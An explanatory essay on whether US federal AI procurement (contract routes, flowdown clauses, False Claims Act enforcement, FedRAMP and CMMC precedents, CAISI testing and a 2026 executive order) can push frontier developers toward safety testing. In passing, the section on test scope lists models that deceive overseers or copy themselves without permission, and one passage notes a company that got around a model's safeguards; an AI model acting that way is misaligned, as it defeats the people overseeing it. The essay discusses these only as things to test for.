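# Whether government purchasing power can shape AI developers' safety practices

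## How governments buy AI, and how a purchase can carry a rule

Public procurement is government buying of goods and services, under rules that private buyers do not face. Suppose a government agency wants a chatbot to help its staff draft letters and search records. The most capable models come from a few companies, often called frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Before the agency signs, it can ask for evidence that someone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to a person who wants to build a biological weapon. The developer may refuse, or agree for a higher price. If it agrees, it may run the test for this customer alone, or it may find it simpler to test every model it releases. In the second case, one purchase has changed how the company treats all its customers, without a new law. People who debate procurement as a tool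 of AI safety disagree about how often that happens, if it happens at all.

Jessica Tillipman (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026) calls the American practice of setting rules through purchases "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. Part of the difficulty is that an agency's power to make demands of a developer depends on how it buys.

### Three routes for a US agency

Most US federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. The government is rewriting the entire FAR. Virtually all agencies already use the new text while the formal rulemaking continues, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

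Agencies usually buy AI under FAR Part 12, which covers commercial products. An agency must buy a commercial product when one meets its needs, and it buys on much the same terms as other customers. Under the new text in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, agencies acquire software on licences "customarily provided to the public", as long as those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. Vendors generally do not have to provide technical information that they do not give the public. For commercial services, the agency relies on the contractor's testing to show that the service meets the contract.

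An agency that wants a chatbot therefore starts from the vendor's paperwork, including the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the government can ask for wider rights than other customers have, but the vendor must agree and often wants something in return. An unpublished report on a model's dangerous capabilities looks very much like the technical information that vendors may keep to themselves. But the phrase about the government's needs leaves an agency room to argue that it cannot responsibly use a model without such a report.

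Many commercial purchases go through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government. Its Schedule is a catalogue of vendors with terms already agreed. An agency that orders from the Schedule inherits those terms and has little authority to change them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran into this limit when it bought a generative AI tool to help draft plans for local communities facing natural disasters. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recounts that FEMA officials said they then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA wanted those tests to improve the planning features, a far more ordinary request than a test for weapons knowledge.

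In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make greater use of GSA's government-wide contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts*, so more purchases are likely to go through them. A safety condition in GSA's master agreements would apply to many agencies at once. If GSA leaves it out, a single agency can do little to add it.

A negotiated contract under FAR Part 15 gives an agency much more freedom to write its own terms on testing, transparency and use, and to bargain over them with each bidder. But negotiating takes time. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award, long enough for a frontier model to go out of date. Tillipman observes that agencies often avoid Part 15 for AI for this reason.

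The last route, the other transaction agreement (OT), lies outside the FAR. It is a contract form, used mostly by the Defense Department, that lets the two sides negotiate from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". Congress created the authority in 1989 for research and later extended it to prototypes and production. A prototype agreement must meet at least one of four conditions, and the participation of a single "nontraditional" contractor is enough. That category is broad enough to include Microsoft, according to GAO's tables. The department's spending commitments through OTs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

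In July 2025 the Pentagon used OTs for its agreements with four AI developers, each worth up to $200 million, though actual spending can fall far below that. Regulation sets almost no default terms for OTs, so an agency could demand a full set of dangerous-capability tests, and a developer could equally write its own limits on use into the agreement. GAO warns that OTs carry a risk of reduced accountability and transparency. A successful prototype can also lead to a production award without a new competition, which gives the company that built it more bargaining power.

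### Buying a model through another company

An agency may use a frontier model without ever dealing with its developer. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's. Integrators, companies that assemble systems from other firms' parts, also sell access to models inside larger products. The agency then has a contract with the seller, which has a separate contract with the developer. If the agency's contract requires testing and the seller fails to deliver it, the agency's complaint is against the seller.

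Agencies sometimes acquire AI without a separate purchase to which they could attach conditions. It often comes as an upgrade, such as Microsoft Copilot, to office software they already license, and the existing agreement then governs the new feature. To change the AI terms, the agency would have to reopen the whole agreement, so in Tillipman's account the vendor's default terms usually stay in place. GSA once bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot with it. Its officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that GSA had never set a requirement for one.

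### Where a condition comes from

Congress, the executive branch, or the official who runs the purchase can set a condition, and how long it lasts depends largely on who set it.

Conditions that rest on statute are the most durable. A table in Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lists the clauses that commercial contracts must include where they apply. More than 60 of its roughly 80 entries come from statutes and seven from executive orders. Agencies may waive or adapt a clause that conflicts with commercial practice only if the clause implements neither a statute nor an executive order. The table includes clauses on child labour, ozone-depleting substances and texting while driving, but none on AI.

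Executive policy can move faster. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, issued a memorandum on buying AI. It told agencies to include contract terms on data, intellectual property and privacy, and encouraged them to test AI products before award. Such a memorandum binds agencies, but its policy must be written into contracts to bind companies, as GSA has been doing with a federal AI clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft from March, instructed contracting officers that they "must insert" the clause in contracts for AI, and took its definition of an American AI system from the OMB memorandum. *AI for Government* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the draft would also have overridden the vendor's own licence terms on AI. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for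 new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued a revised version on 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking.

An administration can cancel its predecessor's orders. GAO notes that a January 2025 executive order rescinded President Biden's order on AI and two OMB memoranda that had followed from it, one of which dealt with buying AI.

That leaves the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign. Under Part 12, the officer needs a formal deviation to add a clause outside the approved list. The officer can still influence the agency's description of what it needs, which may specify a chatbot that has passed certain tests. But few officers are well placed to do this. Officials at all five agencies that GAO studied reported trouble getting technical experts, and officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for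 AI do not yet exist. An officer who wanted a dangerous-capability clause would have to write most of it from scratch, and it would cover only one contract.

### Floors, discriminators and flowdown

A floor is a condition that a bidder must meet to be eligible. Most federal solicitations require bidders to register in a government database, and a company that has not registered cannot win, however good its product. The AI equivalent might be a rule that no agency may buy a model until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, has examined it. A floor applies to every company that wants the sale but gives none of them a reason to exceed it. An agency that sets the floor too high may exclude the model it most wants.

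A discriminator is a feature that the agency does not require but that improves a bidder's rating. For instance, an agency could give a higher technical score to developers that let outside experts test their models. This rewards developers for exceeding the minimum, but they can decide that the extra points are not worth the cost. For Part 12 purchases above $9 million, the solicitation must list every factor that will count. The rules suggest that technical quality, price and past performance are enough for most commercial purchases. A buyer who wants safety to count must therefore list it as a factor or treat it as part of technical quality.

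A flowdown is a clause that a contractor must pass on to its subcontractors and suppliers. The federal clause against human trafficking, for example, requires contractors to include its substance in their subcontracts, so the duty reaches firms that don't deal directly with the government. A flowdown could similarly carry a testing requirement through a cloud company to the AI developer that supplies it. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) warned that GSA's March draft could affect subcontractors and "service providers" as well as the companies that sell through the Schedule. GSA's next draft, in June, was for prime contractors that provide or use language models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

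### How a buyer enforces a condition

Agencies rarely check for themselves whether a contractor keeps every promise. Instead, they ask for a certification, which is a signed statement that the company meets a condition. The law penalizes false certifications.

The heaviest of these penalties come from the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private citizens, often the company's own employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what they recover. This creates a serious legal risk for a developer whose staff worry about safety.

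The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a breach creates liability under the Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knows of a breach and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material. A testing requirement may therefore lose its legal force if an agency routinely ignores breaches of it. The wording of a certification also matters. A statement that a developer ran a particular test on a particular model before release is either true or false, but it is much harder to prove that a company lied when it certified that it manages risk responsibly.

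An agency can also end the contract. Under Part 12 it may terminate for cause, normally after giving the contractor notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it reports the termination to a federal database on contractors' records. It may also terminate for convenience, which requires no fault by the contractor. With an OT, the remedies depend on the agreement's terms. The strength of the threat to terminate depends on how much the developer wants to keep the business, and the threat weakens when the agency's staff have come to depend on the product.

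### The safety practices at stake

Four practices come up most often in proposals to use procurement for AI safety. The first is dangerous-capability evaluation, a structured test of whether a model can do something like plan a cyberattack from start to finish. The second is incident reporting, which means telling an authority when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it. The third is securing model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards. The fourth is publishing a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a developer commits to certain tests and to certain steps if the results are bad.

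Whether a purchase condition changes a company's whole business depends a good deal on what the condition applies to. A product-level requirement applies to the version sold. For example, GSA's contract language for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots, limits how vendors can access the record of employees' chats. A vendor can comply and still use its other customers' chats as before. Requirements about which requests a model refuses are similar, since a developer can train or configure a separate version for one buyer.

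A developer-level requirement concerns how the company works, so it is hard to meet for one customer alone. The clearest case is the security of model weights. If a developer protects the copy that serves the Pentagon but leaves another copy of the same model poorly protected, a thief can steal the other one. Federal contracting already has rules of this type. For contracts above a certain value and length, one clause in the Part 12 table requires the contractor to have a written code of business ethics, which a firm can hardly have for its federal work only.

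Requirements for evaluations and incident reports can cover only the government's system or extend to other customers' use of the model, depending on how the contract is worded. If the government buys the same model as everyone else, its tests also apply to the model other customers use. If it buys a special version, the tests may reveal little about the one on public sale. A duty to report incidents "in performance of this contract" covers only the government's use, while a duty to report every serious incident involving the model covers all customers. A vendor selling on commercial terms has more reason to resist the broader duty.

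## The case that government buying can set safety norms without new laws

People who think government purchasing can set safety norms without legislation expect pressure on developers to build as more buyers adopt the same terms. A developer that refuses a broad duty to report incidents in one contract risks losing one sale. It risks losing many more if every agency wants the same duty, and more still if banks and hospitals copy it. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, gave the fullest recent account of how this might happen. She was responding to a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models but creates no licensing requirement. She argues that procurement can make the arrangement compulsory anyway.

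### How one buyer's preference could become a norm

The argument starts from the federal government's unusual position as a customer. Like any other customer, it can offer a developer more money to test its models more thoroughly, or it can go elsewhere. But it also writes the regulations for its own purchases and decides which companies may sell to it. Tillipman describes it as "simultaneously the largest buyer, the rule writer, and the gatekeeper to federal business".

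Suppose an agency wants its AI suppliers to submit their models to government testing before release. It could begin by making participation a discriminator, a factor that counts in a bidder's favour. No bidder would have to take part, but each would know that its rivals might. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first than a floor, or minimum requirement, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. She adds that a discriminator can later become a floor. Once most serious bidders take part, the agency can make testing a condition of eligibility and exclude hardly anyone.

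The condition could then reach developers that never sign a federal contract. Even without a flowdown clause, a cloud company or integrator that sells a frontier model to an agency has good reason to write the same duties, including incident reports and cooperation with audits, into its own agreement with the developer. The seller certifies that it complies with its federal contract, and it may be liable under the False Claims Act if a failure by the developer makes that certification false.

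Buyers outside the federal government may then ask for the same evidence. Tillipman cites the precedent of Section 508, the law that requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Other large customers began to request the compliance documents that vendors had prepared for federal buyers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* likewise holds that federal AI purchases shape industry standards. State and local governments could quickly copy a federal term because they often buy through shared agreements. The Federation warns that these agreements can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms, but they would spread a good safety condition as easily as a bad one.

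Finally, the developer compares the cost of keeping separate practices for federal and other customers with the cost of applying the stricter set to its whole business. If separate practices cost more, the federal condition ends up protecting people who have never dealt with the government. Axios' *AI policy's new power center*, from March 2026, described this effect for the Pentagon, the biggest federal buyer of technology, whose contract requirements can become "de facto rules" beyond military systems.

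### The argument from cybersecurity

In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) uses cybersecurity as evidence that companies often extend the processes they build for federal buyers to their commercial customers. He was a US Air Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He also argues that the government's position as a major customer has made its cybersecurity framework the "de facto standard" worldwide. Federal contracts exceeded $760 billion a year when he wrote, though AI accounted for only $3.3 billion of awards in 2022.

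The claim about a worldwide standard is weakly supported. Schoemaker's source is a summary of public comments that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected on its own framework. The comments are good evidence of the framework's reputation but poor evidence that federal purchasing caused it to spread. NIST wrote the framework as voluntary guidance, and many organisations with no federal contracts may have adopted it because it was free and useful. Defence contractors must follow security controls from a different NIST document.

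Schoemaker's more direct example is incident reporting. Much of American industry can choose whether to report a cyberattack, but a company that wants Pentagon contracts must report any compromise that affects its contract systems. He says such requirements have increased reporting, though he gives no figures. He recommends a similar duty for AI because developers often build on the same datasets and pretrained models, so a failure in one system may reveal a weakness in many others.

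The idea predates today's frontier models. In February 2021, Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian argued in *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* (Issues in Science and Technology) that changes in federal purchasing might push the largest technology companies towards better practices. They were worried about biased facial recognition and algorithms that scored defendants' risk of crime, and they mostly proposed audits and disclosure.

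Doty and Sarkesian also cited a study which found that federal agencies' own technologists had built 53% of the AI the agencies then used. An agency that can build its own tool can refuse a vendor's terms. No civilian agency can realistically build its own frontier model, so agencies have less bargaining power than they had in 2021. But a condition that a few developers accept today could affect very many products, because so many companies build on their models.

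### Three routes to a requirement

Tillipman describes three ways a voluntary testing programme could become a requirement for federal suppliers. The most formal and visible is for Congress to write it into purchasing law, as it did with accessibility, though she concedes that Congress may never do so.

The executive branch can act alone. The president signs an order, OMB turns it into instructions for agencies, and agencies write contract clauses. Tillipman's example is the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB followed it with a memorandum, and the Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to insert a clause that applies to subcontractors at every tier. The department calls compliance "material" to award and payment. It probably chose that word deliberately, since the False Claims Act applies only to material breaches. This is good evidence that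 an administration can put its AI policy into contracts quickly. But the policy here was ideological neutrality, and agencies have not yet shown the same speed with safety tests.

The least visible pathway requires no government-wide rule. An agency can rate bids partly on whether the company participates in government testing. A contracting officer can consider participation when judging whether a company is "responsible", a requirement for any award. A prime contractor can require it of its suppliers. Much of this is possible even under Part 12, which limits the clauses agencies can add. Outsiders would have trouble following this because the terms would be scattered across thousands of solicitations.

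Tillipman expects developers to go along, and their first reactions fit her prediction. OpenAI said within days of the June order that it would give the government early access, and Anthropic praised the order. She thinks developers want more federal business, hope to help write the details, and see a working voluntary scheme as their best argument against a compulsory one. They had also just seen the Pentagon, after a contract dispute, designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from federal work.

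She expects them to push back. In her experience, contractors rarely abandon the government as a customer, but they bargain hard over terms. The draft order would have given the government 90 days of early access, but after technology executives objected, the signed version allowed up to 30.

### Why agencies would rely on a central tester

Government purchasing can affect safety only if someone tests the models, and most agencies cannot. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that agencies rely heavily on vendors both to decide how to evaluate an AI product and to do the evaluation. In some purchases, federal guidance encourages the contractor to propose its own performance measures because the agency does not yet know what the product will look like. The report mainly concerns biased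 or faulty AI in public services, and its recommendations include standards or certifications modelled on FedRAMP, the federal approval process for cloud services.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder still. To find out how much a model could help a hacker, an agency would need specialists, a secure place to run the tests and classified knowledge of current threats. The Department of Agriculture has little reason to maintain these for a chatbot that drafts letters. A central office such as CAISI can test a model once and share the result, which avoids the waste of thirty agencies repeating the same test. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. In March it agreed to support evaluations for GSA's USAi platform.

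Tillipman adds that agencies have a self-protective reason to favor developers that have been through the government's evaluation. No agency wants to be the one that chose the model behind a major cyberattack, and if something goes wrong, the agency can point to the evaluation. She makes this argument under the heading "The Process Is the Credential". The June order provides for the government to designate some models as "covered", which means that they have unusually strong cyber capabilities. Because that designation is a warning, developers gain their competitive advantage from taking part in the evaluation rather than from the label.

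A credential of this kind may do less for safety than its supporters hope. It shows that the government examined a model, but a developer could receive a worrying result and change very little. Unless agencies also look at results, the norm that spreads will be merely to submit to tests.

Tillipman describes the government's power over its suppliers but does not endorse how it is using that power. She has long criticised regulation by contract as opaque, and as much better at controlling companies than at restraining the government's own use of AI. In her view, the June order makes the opacity worse because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers. Developers cannot see the threshold, and the order gives them no right to challenge a decision that may affect their sales. She accepts that test questions must stay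 secret so that developers cannot game them. But she wants CAISI to publish the method and accredited outside assessors to run many of the tests, with the NSA contributing classified details about threats.

Secrecy also weakens the case for spillover. A hospital can ask a vendor to meet a published standard, but if the standard is classified, it could ask only whether the developer had taken part.

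### FedRAMP, where guidance became a gate

Tillipman argues that federal risk programmes tend to harden over time, and her two examples are FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, suits her argument better. It began in 2011 as an OMB memorandum on how agencies should authorise cloud services. A company that wants approval hires an outside auditor, who checks one cloud product against a common set of security requirements. The auditor reports to the company and the government, and a government official makes the decision. Other agencies can rely on the same work. OMB wrote the memorandum for agencies, but a cloud company without an authorisation soon had little chance of selling to them. Congress put the programme into statute only in 2022, after companies had treated it as a requirement for years.

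With FedRAMP, guidance clearly became a condition of federal sales without a new law. It is much less clear that FedRAMP changed what cloud companies sold to other customers, which is the part of the argument that matters most for AI safety.

### CMMC, where the audit gave way

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has had a rougher history. It originated in a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold such information to follow 110 security requirements from NIST, but at first it relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 the department's inspector general published an audit of contractors, and Schoemaker notes that the nine companies examined were missing many of the controls, including some of the most basic. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) traces CMMC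 to that audit. The department created the programme in 2020 to verify contractors' compliance.

The original plan would have required most suppliers to pass an audit before they could win a contract. Suppliers objected to the burden, and Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that the government, rather than private auditors, should decide who could bid. After 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It issued the revised programme in 2024. The rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025, after several delays and revisions (Clark Hill, *Pentagon to officially implement CMMC 2.0 requirements in contracts by Nov. 10*, 2025).

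In the first phase, most contractors assessed themselves. The second phase, due in November 2026, would have required many more of them to pass an outside audit. The Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, less than three weeks after Tillipman's article. The press release *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, 2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reported that industry executives had been warning of this.

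Cost estimates vary widely. Schoemaker reports a Pentagon figure of about $37,000 a year for assessment and certification, which excludes the cost of the security controls. The Small Business Administration puts certification at up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). There were also too few accredited auditors, a risk GAO had raised in March.

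The Pentagon then asked industry for its views and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that, unsurprisingly for industry respondents, over half supported the pause. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

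The suspension shows that independent checks are the easiest part of a requirement to lose, but it does not refute Tillipman's account. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026) explains that contractors must still follow the NIST requirements, report incidents and pass the duties on to certain subcontractors. They must also post their self-assessment scores. The duty to comply has lasted through several administrations, while the plan for independent checks has shrunk and then stalled. The loss of those checks is serious because, in a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers cited by Schoemaker, 70% said they complied but only 13% met the minimum requirements.

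An AI testing rule could follow either precedent. Schoemaker thinks outside audits worked better in FedRAMP because there were fewer of them and the government kept the final decision. He adds that auditing one product is more manageable than auditing a whole company. A dangerous-capability test examines one model, so it resembles a FedRAMP audit. Inspecting how a developer secures its model weights is closer to CMMC, and is also the kind of condition most likely to protect every customer.

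An audit requirement would be easier to apply to frontier AI developers than to defence contractors. GAO puts the defence industrial base at about 200,000 companies, whereas only a handful train frontier models. Those few could afford an audit, and there would be no great shortage of auditors. However, the complaints that stopped CMMC would return if the requirement also applied to every small company that builds products on those models.

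### What has to be true

The argument depends on five premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. **Developers want federal business enough to accept conditions they would otherwise refuse.** Revenue is one reason to want it, and access to officials or a reputation for reliability may be others. A developer that gives up a large contract to avoid a condition is evidence against this premise.

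2. **The government uses its leverage for safety, and keeps doing so.** It can equally use it to get lower prices, ideological neutrality or fewer limits on military use. A new administration can also drop its predecessor's conditions.

3. **The condition survives drafting and lobbying in a form that still requires something.** The early-access period in the June order shrank by two-thirds before the president signed it.

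4. **Someone can check compliance and will act on the result.** This requires usable tests, enough testers and agencies prepared to turn down a product they want. CMMC is a warning about relying on companies to assess themselves.

5. **The effect reaches customers outside government.** This can happen if a separate federal version would cost the developer more than a single standard for everyone. It can also happen if private buyers and other governments start asking for the same evidence. Either would be enough, but if neither happens, the government will have made only its own purchases safer.

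## Proposals to make AI contracts conditional on safety testing

In a letter to President Trump dated 11 May 2026, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), proposed requiring large AI developers to complete a government evaluation and receive a "greenlight for release" before they could win federal contracts. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the administration was reportedly planning to screen such models before release.

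Three weeks after the letter, the president signed an order that created a voluntary screening process with no contract condition. On the same day, OpenAI proposed a purchasing rule in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for AI into its contracts. These schemes differ in whom they cover, what they test and what happens to a model that does badly.

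### The June order and its unpublished framework

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told several departments to build the classified benchmark of hacking ability that the NSA's director uses to designate "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model is covered while it is still in development. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. This early release is meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, so public release could come later still.

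*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said the only major difference was a cut from 90 days of access to 30, and called it a very small concession.

The order has no rule on purchasing, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a licence without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked it. A contract condition would be easier to defend, because it limits what agencies buy rather than what companies may release, and the order does not change agencies' existing legal powers.

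The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. It would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

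No agency appears to have made participation in the White House's AI framework a condition of a contract. The federal AI clause that GSA issued in October, which Will reported, is separate. Such a condition would be hard to write fairly while the framework's terms are secret. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. If participation were required, such a company could lose a contract for not joining a framework it hadn't been allowed to read.

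The government meanwhile turned to export controls, a stronger tool than purchasing. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took the models off the market. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way traces the decision to a report from another company that had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) writes that the government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had made the model safe. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got clearance for a broad launch in July.

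*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) is a hostile account of these events from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the president on most issues. But *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the result in nearly the same words, even though the group had praised the plan to screen models in its May letter.

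This makes the influence of government buying harder to measure. A developer that has submitted a model for testing since June may have done so to win contracts or, just as plausibly, to avoid an experience like Anthropic's with export controls.

### Which developers and which purchases

Carson's condition would apply to a developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliated companies would count as one, so a developer could not avoid the condition by splitting itself up. Small companies would be exempt. Carson preferred to cover developers rather than individual models because a model's abilities now depend partly on the software tools around it and the computing power it uses when it runs, so a threshold based on the model alone would soon go out of date. *AI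 labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (Godoy, 2026) noted that California's law on safety reporting has a similar threshold.

Americans for Responsible Innovation narrowed its definition of a covered developer in August, in its full plan for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A developer must now have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. A company with $2 billion in AI revenue that spent little on training would meet the May test but might not meet the August one. In May Carson had argued that dollar thresholds capture the frontier better than computing-power thresholds. The August plan acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure and would have a regulator revise the number on a fixed cycle.

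Carson referred only to "federal contracts", which would include a contract for a chatbot that drafts letters for the Department of Agriculture. OpenAI's proposal would limit its ban on purchases that rely on unevaluated frontier models to "sensitive government contexts", but it would also keep unevaluated systems off all government-owned devices. OpenAI's wording is better than Carson's in one respect, because it covers any product or service that relies on such a model, including those an agency buys through Microsoft, Amazon or an integrator. Carson did not mention resellers, and a condition that bound only developers with a federal contract in their own name would miss much of the market.

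OpenAI had been sharing models with the government's testers since 2024, so its proposal would mainly have inconvenienced competitors that had not.

### What the tests would measure

The June order covers only hacking ability. Carson wanted the tests to also cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cited a study of ten language models that found widespread safety gaps in that area. He listed other areas for possible review, including models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves without permission or do AI research on their own. The August plan requires every developer's safety framework to cover weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. A regulator could add areas but not remove any.

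Evaluators can test a bare model or the finished product with its safeguards in place. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing these versions shows what a model could do for someone who stole it or broke its safeguards. OpenAI wants agencies to rely on evaluations of the system as deployed, which show what an ordinary user could get out of it.

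Whether a contract requires tests of the bare model or of the deployed system matters to customers outside government, because a test of the bare model applies to every product built on it. Requiring tests of only the deployed system would be more useful to the agency but less useful to everyone else.

Agencies already have some help with testing, but for more ordinary needs. CAISI's March 2026 memorandum with GSA concerns USAi, GSA's chatbot platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes methods for judging performance, security and functionality in real office work, along with guidelines for assessing a system before and after an agency adopts it. GSA said the goal was to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

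The memorandum places no duty on vendors, but it could lead to one because more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). If GSA refused to offer a model on the platform until CAISI had tested it for dangerous capabilities, it would set a minimum testing requirement for all of those agencies at once.

### Who would run the tests

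CAISI is the obvious candidate to do the testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These built on August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI has since renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI can examine a model before and after release, sometimes in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

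These are research agreements, and the developers can leave them. A contract condition would at first require little that the five companies were not already doing. But it would make leaving more expensive and put pressure on developers outside the group, such as Meta.

CAISI's budget is about $15 million, which Sexton considers too little for systematic testing. He wants at least $100 million a year. If contracts required every large developer to have its models tested by an office of this size, finished models could be left waiting. OpenAI proposes a statutory deadline, after which a developer could release its model without penalty even if CAISI had not finished testing it. This would protect developers from delay, but if CAISI were underfunded, models would be released before it had finished testing them.

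Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the June order. If contracting officers cannot read a review, they can check only that it took place.

Under the June order, the NSA helps design the benchmark and then decides which models meet it. A memo introducing one of the fellows in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and leave the decision to the NSA. These centres already do classified work and take no money from developers. The first year would cost roughly $30 million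 to $75 million.

The memo also warns that developers may see too little benefit in taking part because they cannot examine the benchmark or check that officials apply it evenly. Access to federal contracts would give them a reason to take part, but it would not make the process fairer.

Carson addressed a different conflict of interest, proposing that reviewers step aside if their agency is suing the developer whose models are under review or is in a contract dispute with it. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was by then in court with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply chain risk. Under a strict version of Carson's rule, the NSA could not have judged Anthropic's models while the case lasted. The June order has no such rule.

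### What would happen to a model that failed

Under Carson's proposal, a developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive approval, so one with a bad result would lose federal business. He did not propose a pass mark, a deadline or a right of appeal. Officials would have to create all three, and a developer with a strong case against a refusal would have no obvious place to appeal.

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate models and recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response. Agencies could not buy an unevaluated model for sensitive work. The proposal's weakness is that they could still buy a model that had done badly in its evaluation, because the credential would record only that the developer took part.

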